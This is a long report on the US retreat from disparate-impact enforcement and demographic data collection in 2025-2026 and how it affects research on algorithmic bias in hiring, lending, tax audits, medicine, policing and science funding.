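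The commissioners now reject the usual measurements too. They call BISG "dodgy" and list the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test among the "suspect" methods. Their complaint about BISG has some basis, but the method's errors can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it. Fisher's test is a standard way to calculate whether chance could explain a gap in a small sample, so it protects companies from accusations over gaps that chance could explain.

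The EEOC has not finished withdrawing its hiring guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already issued an interim rule removing references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

Withdrawing the guidelines could also leave future auditors with less data. The guidelines require employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect applicants by race and sex, separately from the EEO-1 report. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, a White House office renewed the paperwork approval for those records until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The renewal lets the EEOC keep requiring the records, but it would not preserve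 the requirement if the agency repealed the guidelines.

### Is disparate impact unconstitutional in hiring?

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that the government may not bring about indirectly what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who passed by doing so.

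The office proposes to save Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, rather than conclude that they are void, by reading them as a way to uncover probable intent. This reading has three limits, each of which would matter for automated hiring.

- Courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related and find against an employer only if a procedure has no plausible connection with the job. Almost any model trained on data about workers' performance would pass.
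- The claimant must show which practice caused the gap. An applicant who never sees the employer's software may struggle to do this, although Title VII lets claimants challenge a whole process if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.
- The claimant must prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, including on cost. By that standard, the lender's alternative model above might fail because of the extra tenth of a point in defaults. Finding a better candidate takes inputs and outcome labels that claimants rarely have at the start.

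Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a published reply by former EEOC leaders. They point out that the Supreme Court has for years treated Title VII's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and neglects the majority's rule, which allowed an employer to take race into account to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it had a strong basis in evidence for expecting that liability.

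The office has more recent support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The present Court might therefore narrow Title VII too, but the statute's text is a serious obstacle. In 1991 Congress wrote into Title VII that the employer must prove business necessity, and a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with that burden.

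### The credit dispute and the lawsuits

The government's textual argument is stronger for credit than for employment or housing. *Inclusive Communities* held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and covering it fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act has a similar phrase. ECOA, which has no such phrase, forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other attributes. The Office of Legal Counsel reads that wording as referring to the lender's reasons.

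The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argue instead that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is itself enough to allow disparate-impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center adds that congressional committees endorsed the effects test when Congress expanded ECOA in 1976, and that Congress later amended the Act several times without rejecting the test. Eight federal agencies confirmed the test in 1994. Several lower courts have accepted it or assumed that it applied, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

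The Justice Department has changed its advice on disparate impact under ECOA. In 2018, during President Trump's first term, the Office of Legal Counsel informally told the CFPB that reading disparate impact into ECOA was reasonable. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and the office now asks which reading is best. That ruling also means judges owe no deference to the new Regulation B.

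Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule.

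The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to NCLC's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. The first case was still open then, since Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the second as widening an ongoing battle. Even a complete victory would only restore the old regulation, and a court would still have to decide what ECOA means the next time a lender challenged a disparate-impact claim.

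### What claimants can still do

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute. Private claimants can therefore still bring disparate impact claims in most areas where companies use algorithms to judge people.

| Decision | Federal statute | Can a private claimant rely on disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
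| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII | Yes, the statute says so |
| Hiring, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, though two appeals courts exclude job applicants |
| Hiring, by disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes |
| Mortgages and home-equity loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | ECOA | Unsettled; a court would have to reject the CFPB's reading |
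| Programmes with federal funds | Title VI | No, since 2001 |

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* lists AI résumé reviews among the barriers that keep qualified workers out of jobs. Workers can still challenge these reviews in court under Title VII.

Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulators for getting evidence from lenders. Bank examiners can inspect a lender's decisions before anyone has complained, but a private claimant must allege plausible facts before a court will make the company hand over its records. Published data such as the HMDA records can supply those facts for mortgages, but nothing similar exists for credit cards. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

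### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of private enforcement is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruiting software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

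In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. If the law had required proof of intent, the case would probably have ended with that dismissal. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to its software. The EEOC, under its previous leadership, had filed a brief supporting that outcome.

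In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday. The company had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. It denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

A case that gets this far can give claimants evidence about a system that no researcher could demand to see. In discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, claimants can ask for applicants' records and scores, the tool's documentation and the company's own tests. Their experts can then compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. In July 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features. Researchers who searched employers' websites in New York could not find out which employers used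 such features.

Discovery has serious limits as a source of knowledge, though. More than two years passed before other applicants could be invited to join the case, and a vendor can replace its model several times in that period. Lawyers and statistical experts are expensive, so most rejected applicants will never find anyone to take their case. Employers hold some of the records, and if they stop recording applicants' race, experts in the next case will have less data to analyze.

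Secrecy is the largest obstacle to research. Courts usually issue orders that let only the lawyers and their experts see trade secrets and personal data. If the parties settle, the experts' findings may never become public. Outsiders may then learn only the size of the payment, even if the claimants know exactly how the tool treated them.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

State attorneys general can demand records without waiting for a private lawsuit. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used automated models to judge applicants. The attorney general alleged that one model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A graduate with a good job and a clean record could lose points because former classmates had defaulted. The state also objected to a rule that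 automatically rejected some immigrants.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires Earnest to test them regularly, set up internal controls and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations. The state investigated a disparity and secured a duty to test, which federal agencies now decline to do. The test results go to the state, so independent researchers still cannot see them.

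Several other states have laws that would let them bring similar cases. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have strong credit-discrimination laws, according to NCLC, and New Jersey recently adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in lending, housing and employment. In May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law. But many states have a credit-discrimination law that does not clearly address disparate impact, and Mississippi has no credit-discrimination law. Executive Order 14281 also directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, so these state laws may face legal challenges.

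### Have companies stopped testing?

Nobody appears to have published data on whether companies test their systems for bias less than they did before 2025. Companies rarely disclose internal tests, and many have their lawyers commission them to keep the results confidential.

The only documented reduction in testing-related duties is small. When the FTC issued its statement, it also eased the compliance terms of settlements with two car dealer groups, Napleton and Passport, and with a person formerly associated with a third, Coulter, according to the FTC's announcement. CBT News' *FTC ends disparate-impact discrimination claims, revises dealer compliance obligations* (2026) describes the earlier terms as statistical disparate-impact requirements. It is unknown whether the dealers have since stopped checking their prices for racial gaps.

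Law firms mostly advise clients to keep testing. DLA Piper's *US federal* recommends that employers continue to monitor adverse impact despite the Justice Department's opinion. Best and Hayes (2025) told lenders, landlords and employers to carry on as usual because the executive order had not changed the law. Their firm represents the claimants in the first Regulation B lawsuit, and lawyers in general have a financial interest in recommending compliance work. Law firms' advice is also weak evidence of what clients do.

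The incentives now differ by industry. Title VII claims still give employers a clear reason to continue, and the Fair Housing Act does the same for mortgage lenders. Lenders that offer credit cards or car loans face less risk under federal law. ECOA allows five years to sue, so these lenders would normally worry about lawsuits under the next administration, but the Act also protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That protection may cover decisions made under the new Regulation B.

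Political pressure may also discourage companies from correcting the bias they find. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the advocacy group Free Press accuses the government of proposing a separate policy that would press AI companies not to fix algorithmic bias. A proposal does not show that any company has changed its models. If testing does fall, the first place to look is consumer lending in states without a disparate-impact rule, where lenders have little legal reason to test and outsiders have no public records that would reveal disparities.

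## Which research programmes are affected?

The losses are uneven because each field has its own data sources. Mortgage researchers still get new records every year, while researchers who compare transgender people with others have lost many of their federal sources. Researchers who study credit cards and car loans already lacked public application records.

The table sorts research programmes into four classes. A stopped programme gets no new data or money, and a degraded one continues with less detail. A programme is at risk if it has lost little so far, but a pending proposal, staff cuts or an agency's change of mind could end something it depends on. The rest are largely unaffected.

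| Research programme | Class in December 2026 | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lending | Largely unaffected | Yearly HMDA data |
| Small-business lending | Degraded | Section 1071 data, which the CFPB cut back before collection began |
| Segregation between workplaces | At risk | EEO-1 reports |
| Race in the federal workforce | Stopped | FedScope, which no longer includes race |
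| Hiring tools | Largely unaffected | Invented applicants and employers' own records |
| Tax audits | At risk | Confidential tax records and census surname tables |
| Hunger and food aid | Stopped | The household food security survey |
| Medical software tested on hospital records | Largely unaffected | Hospitals' own files |
| Medical equations based on national surveys | At risk | The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey |
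| Pregnancy and birth | Degraded | The Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System |
| Misconduct by federal police | Stopped | The National Law Enforcement Accountability Database |
| Predictive policing | At risk | The federal survey of drug use |
| Transgender people in federal surveys | Mostly stopped | Deleted gender identity questions |
| Grant-funded work on AI bias | Partly stopped, extent unknown | National Science Foundation grants |
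| Fairness research with federal standards staff | Degraded | A 2025 research agreement |

### Mortgages

Until 2019, the public HMDA records lacked three facts that lenders said would explain why they turned down more Black and Latino applicants: the applicant's debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and the credit score. The Dodd-Frank Act then added the first two to the public records. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) tested whether accounting for these two facts eliminated the racial gap in denials.

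The Markup, a news organisation, started with more than 17 million mortgage applications from 2019. It kept only applications for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, to buy a home to live in, and only those that ended in a loan or a denial. That left about 2.4 million. It then used a regression to compare applicants of different races while holding 16 other factors constant, including income, loan size, debt and the neighbourhood's racial make-up.

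The odds of denial were still 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for similar white applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 times as high for Latino applicants.

The Markup presented these odds ratios as how many "times as likely" applicants were to be denied, which somewhat overstates the disparities. If lenders deny 10% of white applicants, the odds of denial are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 1 to 5, a denial rate of 16.7%, which is 1.67 times the rate for white applicants.

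Even a dataset this large supported few local conclusions. Of 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, 709 had too few applications for a meaningful result. The Markup found a large gap for at least one group in 89 areas. It also tested the 72 lenders with at least 5,000 applications and got statistically clear results for 26. If the CFPB exempted more lenders or removed fields, research on individual cities and lenders would be affected first.

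Industry groups objected that The Markup's study left out credit scores, which lenders report to the government but the CFPB withholds from the public to protect borrowers' privacy. The Mortgage Bankers Association said that regulators themselves do not consider gaps in HMDA denials alone enough to assess fair lending. According to CFPB figures that The Markup cites, the median score among Black applicants for standard conventional loans was 724, about 35 points below the white median, so some of the gap that The Markup attributed to race must reflect credit scores.

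The CFPB found that gaps persisted after it accounted for scores. Economists who have analysed the confidential version of the data also find a remaining gap, but of only one or two percentage points, because measured risk explains most of the difference. They conclude that unequal treatment has played a smaller role in recent years than older research suggested. In the example above, The Markup's odds would mean a gap of 6.7 points. The samples differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the public data probably make unequal treatment look larger than it is.

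The public file also doesn't show whether an algorithm was responsible. It lists the underwriting software the lender used but not the software's recommendation, which staff can override, so a wide gap could come from a biased model or from staff overruling a fair one.

Federal officials nevertheless cited the study's findings when they announced a campaign against mortgage discrimination in October 2021, The Markup reported.

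Researchers have since also used the HMDA records to test language models for racial bias. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real HMDA applications, assigned each a race and a credit score, and asked a language model whether to approve the loan. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the model to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in the newer models they tested on lending, so the result may be out of date, but the method works with any model. The HMDA data make the applicants realistic, and anyone can repeat the test with the latest release.

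### Small-business credit

No dataset like HMDA exists for small-business lending, so researchers have relied on records from the Paycheck Protection Program. The government guaranteed loans under this programme during the pandemic and later published them with the borrowers' names. Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2024) estimated owners' race, partly from names and addresses, and found that Black-owned firms were more likely than others to get their loans from online lenders. They also found that small banks lent more to Black-owned firms when they automated their processing.

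This evidence suggests that automation can reduce discrimination, but it comes from loans whose risk the government bore, so lenders had little reason to judge whether a firm would repay. Section 1071 was supposed to supply data on ordinary lending, where lenders have to make that judgment.

If the 2026 rule excludes many online lenders, as Steptoe expects, researchers won't be able to repeat Howell and colleagues' comparison properly. Without loan prices, they also won't be able to test whether automated lenders approve Black owners but charge them more. The programme is therefore weaker than it would have been under the 2023 rule.

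### Workforces and hiring tools

Sociologists and economists have used EEO-1 reports to study how employers change over decades. For a 2006 study, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined the reports of 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their diversity practices. Making someone responsible for diversity raised the share of women and Black people in management more than training did. In 2018, John-Paul Ferguson and Rembrand Koning used the reports to show that racial segregation between workplaces was worse than a generation earlier.

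These studies followed individual workplaces using reports that the EEOC shares with researchers only under confidentiality agreements. Household surveys cannot replace these reports because the surveys do not show who works together. If the EEOC finalises its proposal, researchers could still study past segregation but could not tell whether it continues to grow.

EEO-1 reports are much less useful for studying hiring tools. They count an employer's workers, so they leave out rejected applicants, and they do not record whether the employer used an algorithm.

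Workforce figures also respond slowly to changes in hiring. Suppose an employer has 1,000 professionals, 200 of them Black, and replaces 100 people a year. Those who leave have the same racial mix as the workforce. The employer then adopts a screening tool that cuts the Black share of new hires from 20% to 10%. After a year, 20 Black workers have left and 10 have joined, so the Black share of the workforce falls only to 19%. It would also be 19% if hiring had stayed the same and 30 Black workers had left. An outsider with only the report could not tell a biased tool from a high resignation rate among Black workers.

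Ending EEO-1 would therefore remove a possible warning sign but stop few audits of hiring tools, because testers can still send fictitious applications and employers can still audit their own records. In an experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points.

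Research on the federal workforce has lost more. Race data disappeared from FedScope in March 2025, during a wave of layoffs, so researchers cannot use the public portal to check whether those layoffs disproportionately affected Black employees.

### Tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to audit, and it does not ask taxpayers their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. According to the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, the difference in the paper's 2023 version was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Together, these ranges imply that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.6% of Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% of others.

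The result is a range because the team had to estimate race from names and addresses, using a method related to BISG. It calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to give an estimate that is too low and the other one that is too high.

Suppose the IRS audits two groups of 100,000 taxpayers at the following rates. The researcher can see only the first two rows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
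| Share who are Black | 80% | 20% |
| Audit rate, everyone | 1.40% | 0.56% |
| Audit rate, Black taxpayers | 1.60% | 1.20% |
| Audit rate, other taxpayers | 0.60% | 0.40% |

The true audit rates are 1.52% for Black taxpayers and 0.44% for others, a gap of 1.08 percentage points. The first method weights by probability, counting each person in Group 1 as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer. It gives a gap of 0.50 points, which is too small because the method ignores differences between Black and other taxpayers within each group.

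The second method draws a straight line through the two observed audit rates and extends it to imaginary groups with no Black taxpayers and only Black taxpayers. The audit rate rises by 0.84 percentage points as the Black share rises by 60 points, so the full gap would be 0.84/0.6, or 1.40 points. This estimate is too large because it includes the effects of other differences between the groups, not just race.

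In general, let *Y* record whether the IRS audited someone, *B* whether the person is Black and *b* the estimated probability of being Black. If those probabilities are accurate:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)]/Var(*B*)

line gap = true gap + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)]/Var(*b*)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked these conditions with voter records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race. Their range is narrower than the one Kallus and colleagues calculate because Kallus and colleagues don't assume these conditions hold.

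Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that find nothing, or concentrating on wrongly claimed credits, tended to raise their rate. As with the health-cost algorithm, the choice of target produced a disparity without using race.

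The IRS largely accepted the finding. Its commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee in May 2023 that the agency's own early research also suggested that it audited Black taxpayers disproportionately. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail that focus on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits. The change should narrow the gap, but outsiders need tax records to check whether it does.

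This research is at risk because it depends on tax records. The team included Treasury economists and had access that the government can refuse to the next group. A follow-up would also need the census tables of names and neighbourhoods, which will become less accurate in the 2030s if the census stops asking about race.

Some research on benefits has already lost a source of data. An auditor checking whether a state's software wrongly cuts off food aid would want to know which groups go hungry. The Department of Agriculture announced in September 2025 that it would end its yearly report on household food security, which gave rates of food insecurity by race. State case files can still show whose benefits the software cut, but not how many people outside the programme needed help.

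### Medical algorithms

Audits of medical software often use hospital records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and the federal changes do not affect those records. National surveys matter more for the simpler equations that doctors use to decide what counts as normal.

Lung tests are an example. A doctor compares a patient's breathing with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also adjusted for race, which lowered the expected values for Black patients, so a Black patient with damaged lungs could appear healthy. James Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that removing race from the equations could change the diagnosis of breathing impairment for 12.5 million Americans and raise disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion a year.

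One of the main sources for lung function equations was the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which sends staff to examine and interview a sample of Americans. Few other sources measure lung function and record race in a nationally representative sample. Researchers can repeat the calculations with the existing files, but an equation for the 2030s will need new measurements. The survey depends on the kind of staff and contracts that the Federation of American Scientists warns agencies are losing.

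The loss of data has already weakened pregnancy research. Without national weights for the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System, researchers can no longer easily combine state data into national estimates. A hospital that buys software to predict complications may therefore find it harder to check whether its patients resemble other new mothers.

Some health research has also continued under a different description. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how award reviews at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2025 affected the official category for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Of the projects in the category in 2024 that had no entry a year later, 150 appeared in termination records and 838 did not. Many of the 838 may have finished. Other projects kept their funding but dropped out of the category, so the agency's totals are a poor guide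 to how much research has ended.

### Policing

The closure of the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database was a loss for police oversight, but it has little effect on research on algorithms. The database listed disciplinary records so that agencies could check an officer's past before hiring. Only law-enforcement agencies could search it. It covered federal officers' conduct, not the people they stopped, so researchers could not have used it to test whether a risk score or patrol software was biased.

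Most research on those tools uses state and local records, as ProPublica's study of COMPAS did. To avoid the bias in arrest records, researchers need data that does not come from the police.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) combined the federal government's household survey on drug use with population data to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California, and found them spread across the city. Police had made most of their drug arrests in a few neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents. When the researchers fed those arrests to a published version of the PredPol patrol algorithm, it would have sent police back to the same areas. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

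Research that uses the survey is at risk because in April 2025 the health department laid off the team that ran it, although the department still published the 2024 results that July. Studies that compare risk scores with later arrests are largely unaffected.

### Research on transgender people

Deleting gender identity from surveys has stopped researchers from updating comparisons between transgender people and other adults. The Household Pulse Survey, for example, once let them compare the two groups' income or employment, but they now have only the old answers.

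Private surveys are a weak substitute for federal ones because few adults are transgender. If 1% of adults are transgender, a survey of 2,000 adults will include about 20 of them. If their employment rate is near 70%, the survey's estimate of that rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A federal survey of 100,000 adults would include about 1,000 transgender people and reduce the margin to about 3 points.

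Testers can still audit software directly. In 2019 Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues ran photographs that people had posted with labels such as "transman" through commercial face-analysis services. The services correctly classified about 98% of cisgender women, but misclassified trans men as women up to 38% of the time. The study did not require a federal survey, but if an employer installed such a service, researchers would have no current federal benchmark for estimating how many transgender applicants it might affect.

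### Cancelled science grants

On 18 April 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computer science, began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, put the first wave of NSF cancellations at 402 grants. Nextgov/FCW counted about 430 from a spreadsheet it had obtained (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*). Later totals come from The Hechinger Report, the official list summarised in COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*, Physics Today, and *NSF grant data update* by Scott (2026), who works on Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled grants.

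| Date | Grants | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, first wave | 402 | $233 million | DOGE |
| April 2025, first wave | About 430 | $328 million | Nextgov/FCW |
| 7 May 2025 | Nearly 1,400 | $1 billion | The Hechinger Report |
| 21 May 2025 | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | COSSA |
| 29 August 2025 | 1,552, plus 417 possibly reinstated | About $860 million unspent | Physics Today |
| June 2026 | Those still terminated | $762 million unspent | Scott |

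The last two values are lower partly because they count only unspent money. If NSF cancels a $600,000 grant after the researcher has spent $400,000, the grant's value is $600,000 but the loss is $200,000. Scott also changed how the project estimates unspent money, so the fall from $860 million to $762 million does not measure how much NSF restored.

The government terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from NIH and other agencies in 2025, with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

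### How many of the grants were about algorithmic fairness?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the terminated grants that funded research on algorithmic discrimination. The overall total is a poor guide because nearly half the grants on NSF's May 2025 list, and most of the money, were for science education. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* includes an early tally of 1,043 grants, of which 85, worth $44.6 million, were from the computing directorate. Many of those 85 probably had nothing to do with bias, and some fairness projects would have been in the social sciences.

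Searching the grants for words such as "bias" or "diversity" would not give a reliable count either. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* describes one cancelled project that used "diversity" only about birds. Someone would have to read the abstracts to get an accurate count.

According to IBJ, one cancelled project studied how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that NSF withdrew two grants in 2025 from GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for women. The paper also reports that some researchers changed topics so they could keep supporting their students, a change that would not appear in a list of terminated grants.

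A related loss was Casey Fiesler's project at the University of Colorado Boulder, which taught the public about AI. Miller and Zimmer (2025) report that she received no official explanation and had considered it the safest of her three grants.

NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) allows studies of protected characteristics when these are "intrinsic to the research question" and the work fits the agency's priorities. An audit that compares a model's errors by race could meet that test. But under the same policy, projects whose benefits are limited to particular groups do not fit those priorities. NSF also does not consider appeals from researchers whose grants it cancels on this basis, so a cautious applicant might reasonably choose another subject.

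### Which grants did the courts restore?

Researchers at the University of California have had the most success in getting grants restored. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered several agencies to restore the university's grants while a lawsuit continued. According to NSF, it was reinstating 114 awards by the end of the month.

The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld only part of the order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The judges kept it for researchers whose grants the agencies had cancelled because of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), since punishing a viewpoint probably violates the First Amendment. They reversed it for researchers who argued only that the agencies had sent form letters without individual reasons. They held that this claim is essentially about money owed under a contract, so an ordinary federal trial court probably cannot hear it. A fairness researcher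 therefore has a stronger case if she can show that the government objected to her viewpoint than if she can show only that it gave her no individual reason.

On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026), so the remaining order stands while the lawsuit continues. Estimates of the money involved range from $150 million (Daily Bruin, *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension*, 2026) to about $324 million (Feldesman, *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants*, 2026) to roughly $1 billion (LAist, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026). The estimates may cover different agencies or stages of the case.

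Researchers elsewhere have not won the same protection. In September 2025, a judge in Washington refused to halt the cancellation of about 1,600 NSF grants while a lawsuit over them continued (Doyle, *Trump’s NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*, 2025). The same judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics*, 2026). A researcher in California's public university system could therefore be protected from a grant cancellation while one elsewhere with a similar project on AI bias is not.

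Restored grants can still be suspended. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) found that NSF had cancelled two of these grants in 2025 and restored them under the court order. Suspensions do not appear in the public grant records, and by May 2026 NSF had not updated its own list of terminations for almost a year.

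### Changed instructions at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, including some for AI. Outside researchers who work with its AI institute sign a standard agreement. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new version no longer mentioned AI fairness, AI safety or responsible AI. The earlier version had encouraged partners to help find and fix model behaviour that discriminates by race, gender, age or wealth. The new one made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

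Ideological bias usually means a political slant in a model's answers. Measuring it requires different tests from checking whether a model rejects more women than men, so a partner cannot satisfy both instructions with the same work. Universities can still study discrimination on their own, but after the change a federal partner no longer encourages them to.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on NIST to remove references to DEI from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's 2023 edition lists fairness, including the management of harmful bias, among the features of trustworthy AI. A company that tests for bias because the guide recommends it would have one less reason to continue if NIST removed that recommendation.

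NIST's own tests would be the hardest to replace. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at the agency tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs from government files, including visa applications and police mugshots. Many wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or Black than when they were white. Academics can test a few commercial products, but they have neither those photographs nor the authority that persuades developers to submit their software. The tests are separate from the 2025 agreement, but researchers will see future results by race only if NIST chooses to publish them.

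## How strong are the arguments for collecting less demographic data?

Supporters of collecting less demographic data make several independent arguments. Some are predictions about how employers, lenders or citizens behave, which evidence can test. Others concern what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and research alone cannot settle that question.

### Should the government be colourblind?

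The Constitution requires a census to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Census Bureau argues that race is "immaterial" to this purpose and that the count should be "colorblind". The Bureau is right that dividing the seats takes only a headcount.

Others argue more broadly that counting by race teaches people to think in racial terms. In *Freeing People From the Left Starts With the U.S. Census*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Gonzalez (2024) says that once the government creates a category such as "Hispanic", people start to see themselves and behave as members of that group. In *President Trump Can Stop Racial Profiling Immediately*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Early (2026) adds that the categories make little sense. Spaniards count as Hispanic while other Europeans count as white, and Turks also count as white although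 nearly all of Turkey is in Asia. He wants the government to stop collecting and publishing racial data altogether.

Demographic categories are crude, but people who discriminate also rely on crude categories. An employer who rejects applicants with Black-sounding names does so without checking their ancestry. To detect this, a researcher needs roughly the categories the employer has in mind, even if they poorly describe where people come from.

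It is hard to test whether official counting makes people more racially minded. Early himself notes that about 20% of newly married couples are now interracial. The Pew Research Center put the share of newlyweds with a spouse of another race or ethnicity at 3% in 1967 and 17% in 2015. The government counted people by race throughout those years, so counting did not stop racial boundaries from weakening, though they might have weakened faster without it.

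People who object on principle to the state classifying citizens by race do not rely on that prediction, and they consider the principle more important than the lost research. But they disagree about exceptions. Gonzalez cites the sociologist Nathan Glazer, who came to favour ending the collection of racial data but would have kept it for Black Americans because of their history.

### Do workforce reports lead to quotas?

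Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, has a more practical objection to the EEO-1 report. In the transcript of the EEOC's *Meeting of July 21, 2026* (2026), she says that employers who see a statistical imbalance may wrongly think they can correct it by making decisions based on race or sex, and that employers whose numbers look balanced may wrongly think they have nothing to fix.

The second mistake is a real risk, because a workforce changes so slowly that its headcount can look balanced for years after an employer starts using a biased hiring tool. But that is a reason to collect hiring data in addition to headcounts, and the proposal would remove the headcounts without replacing them.

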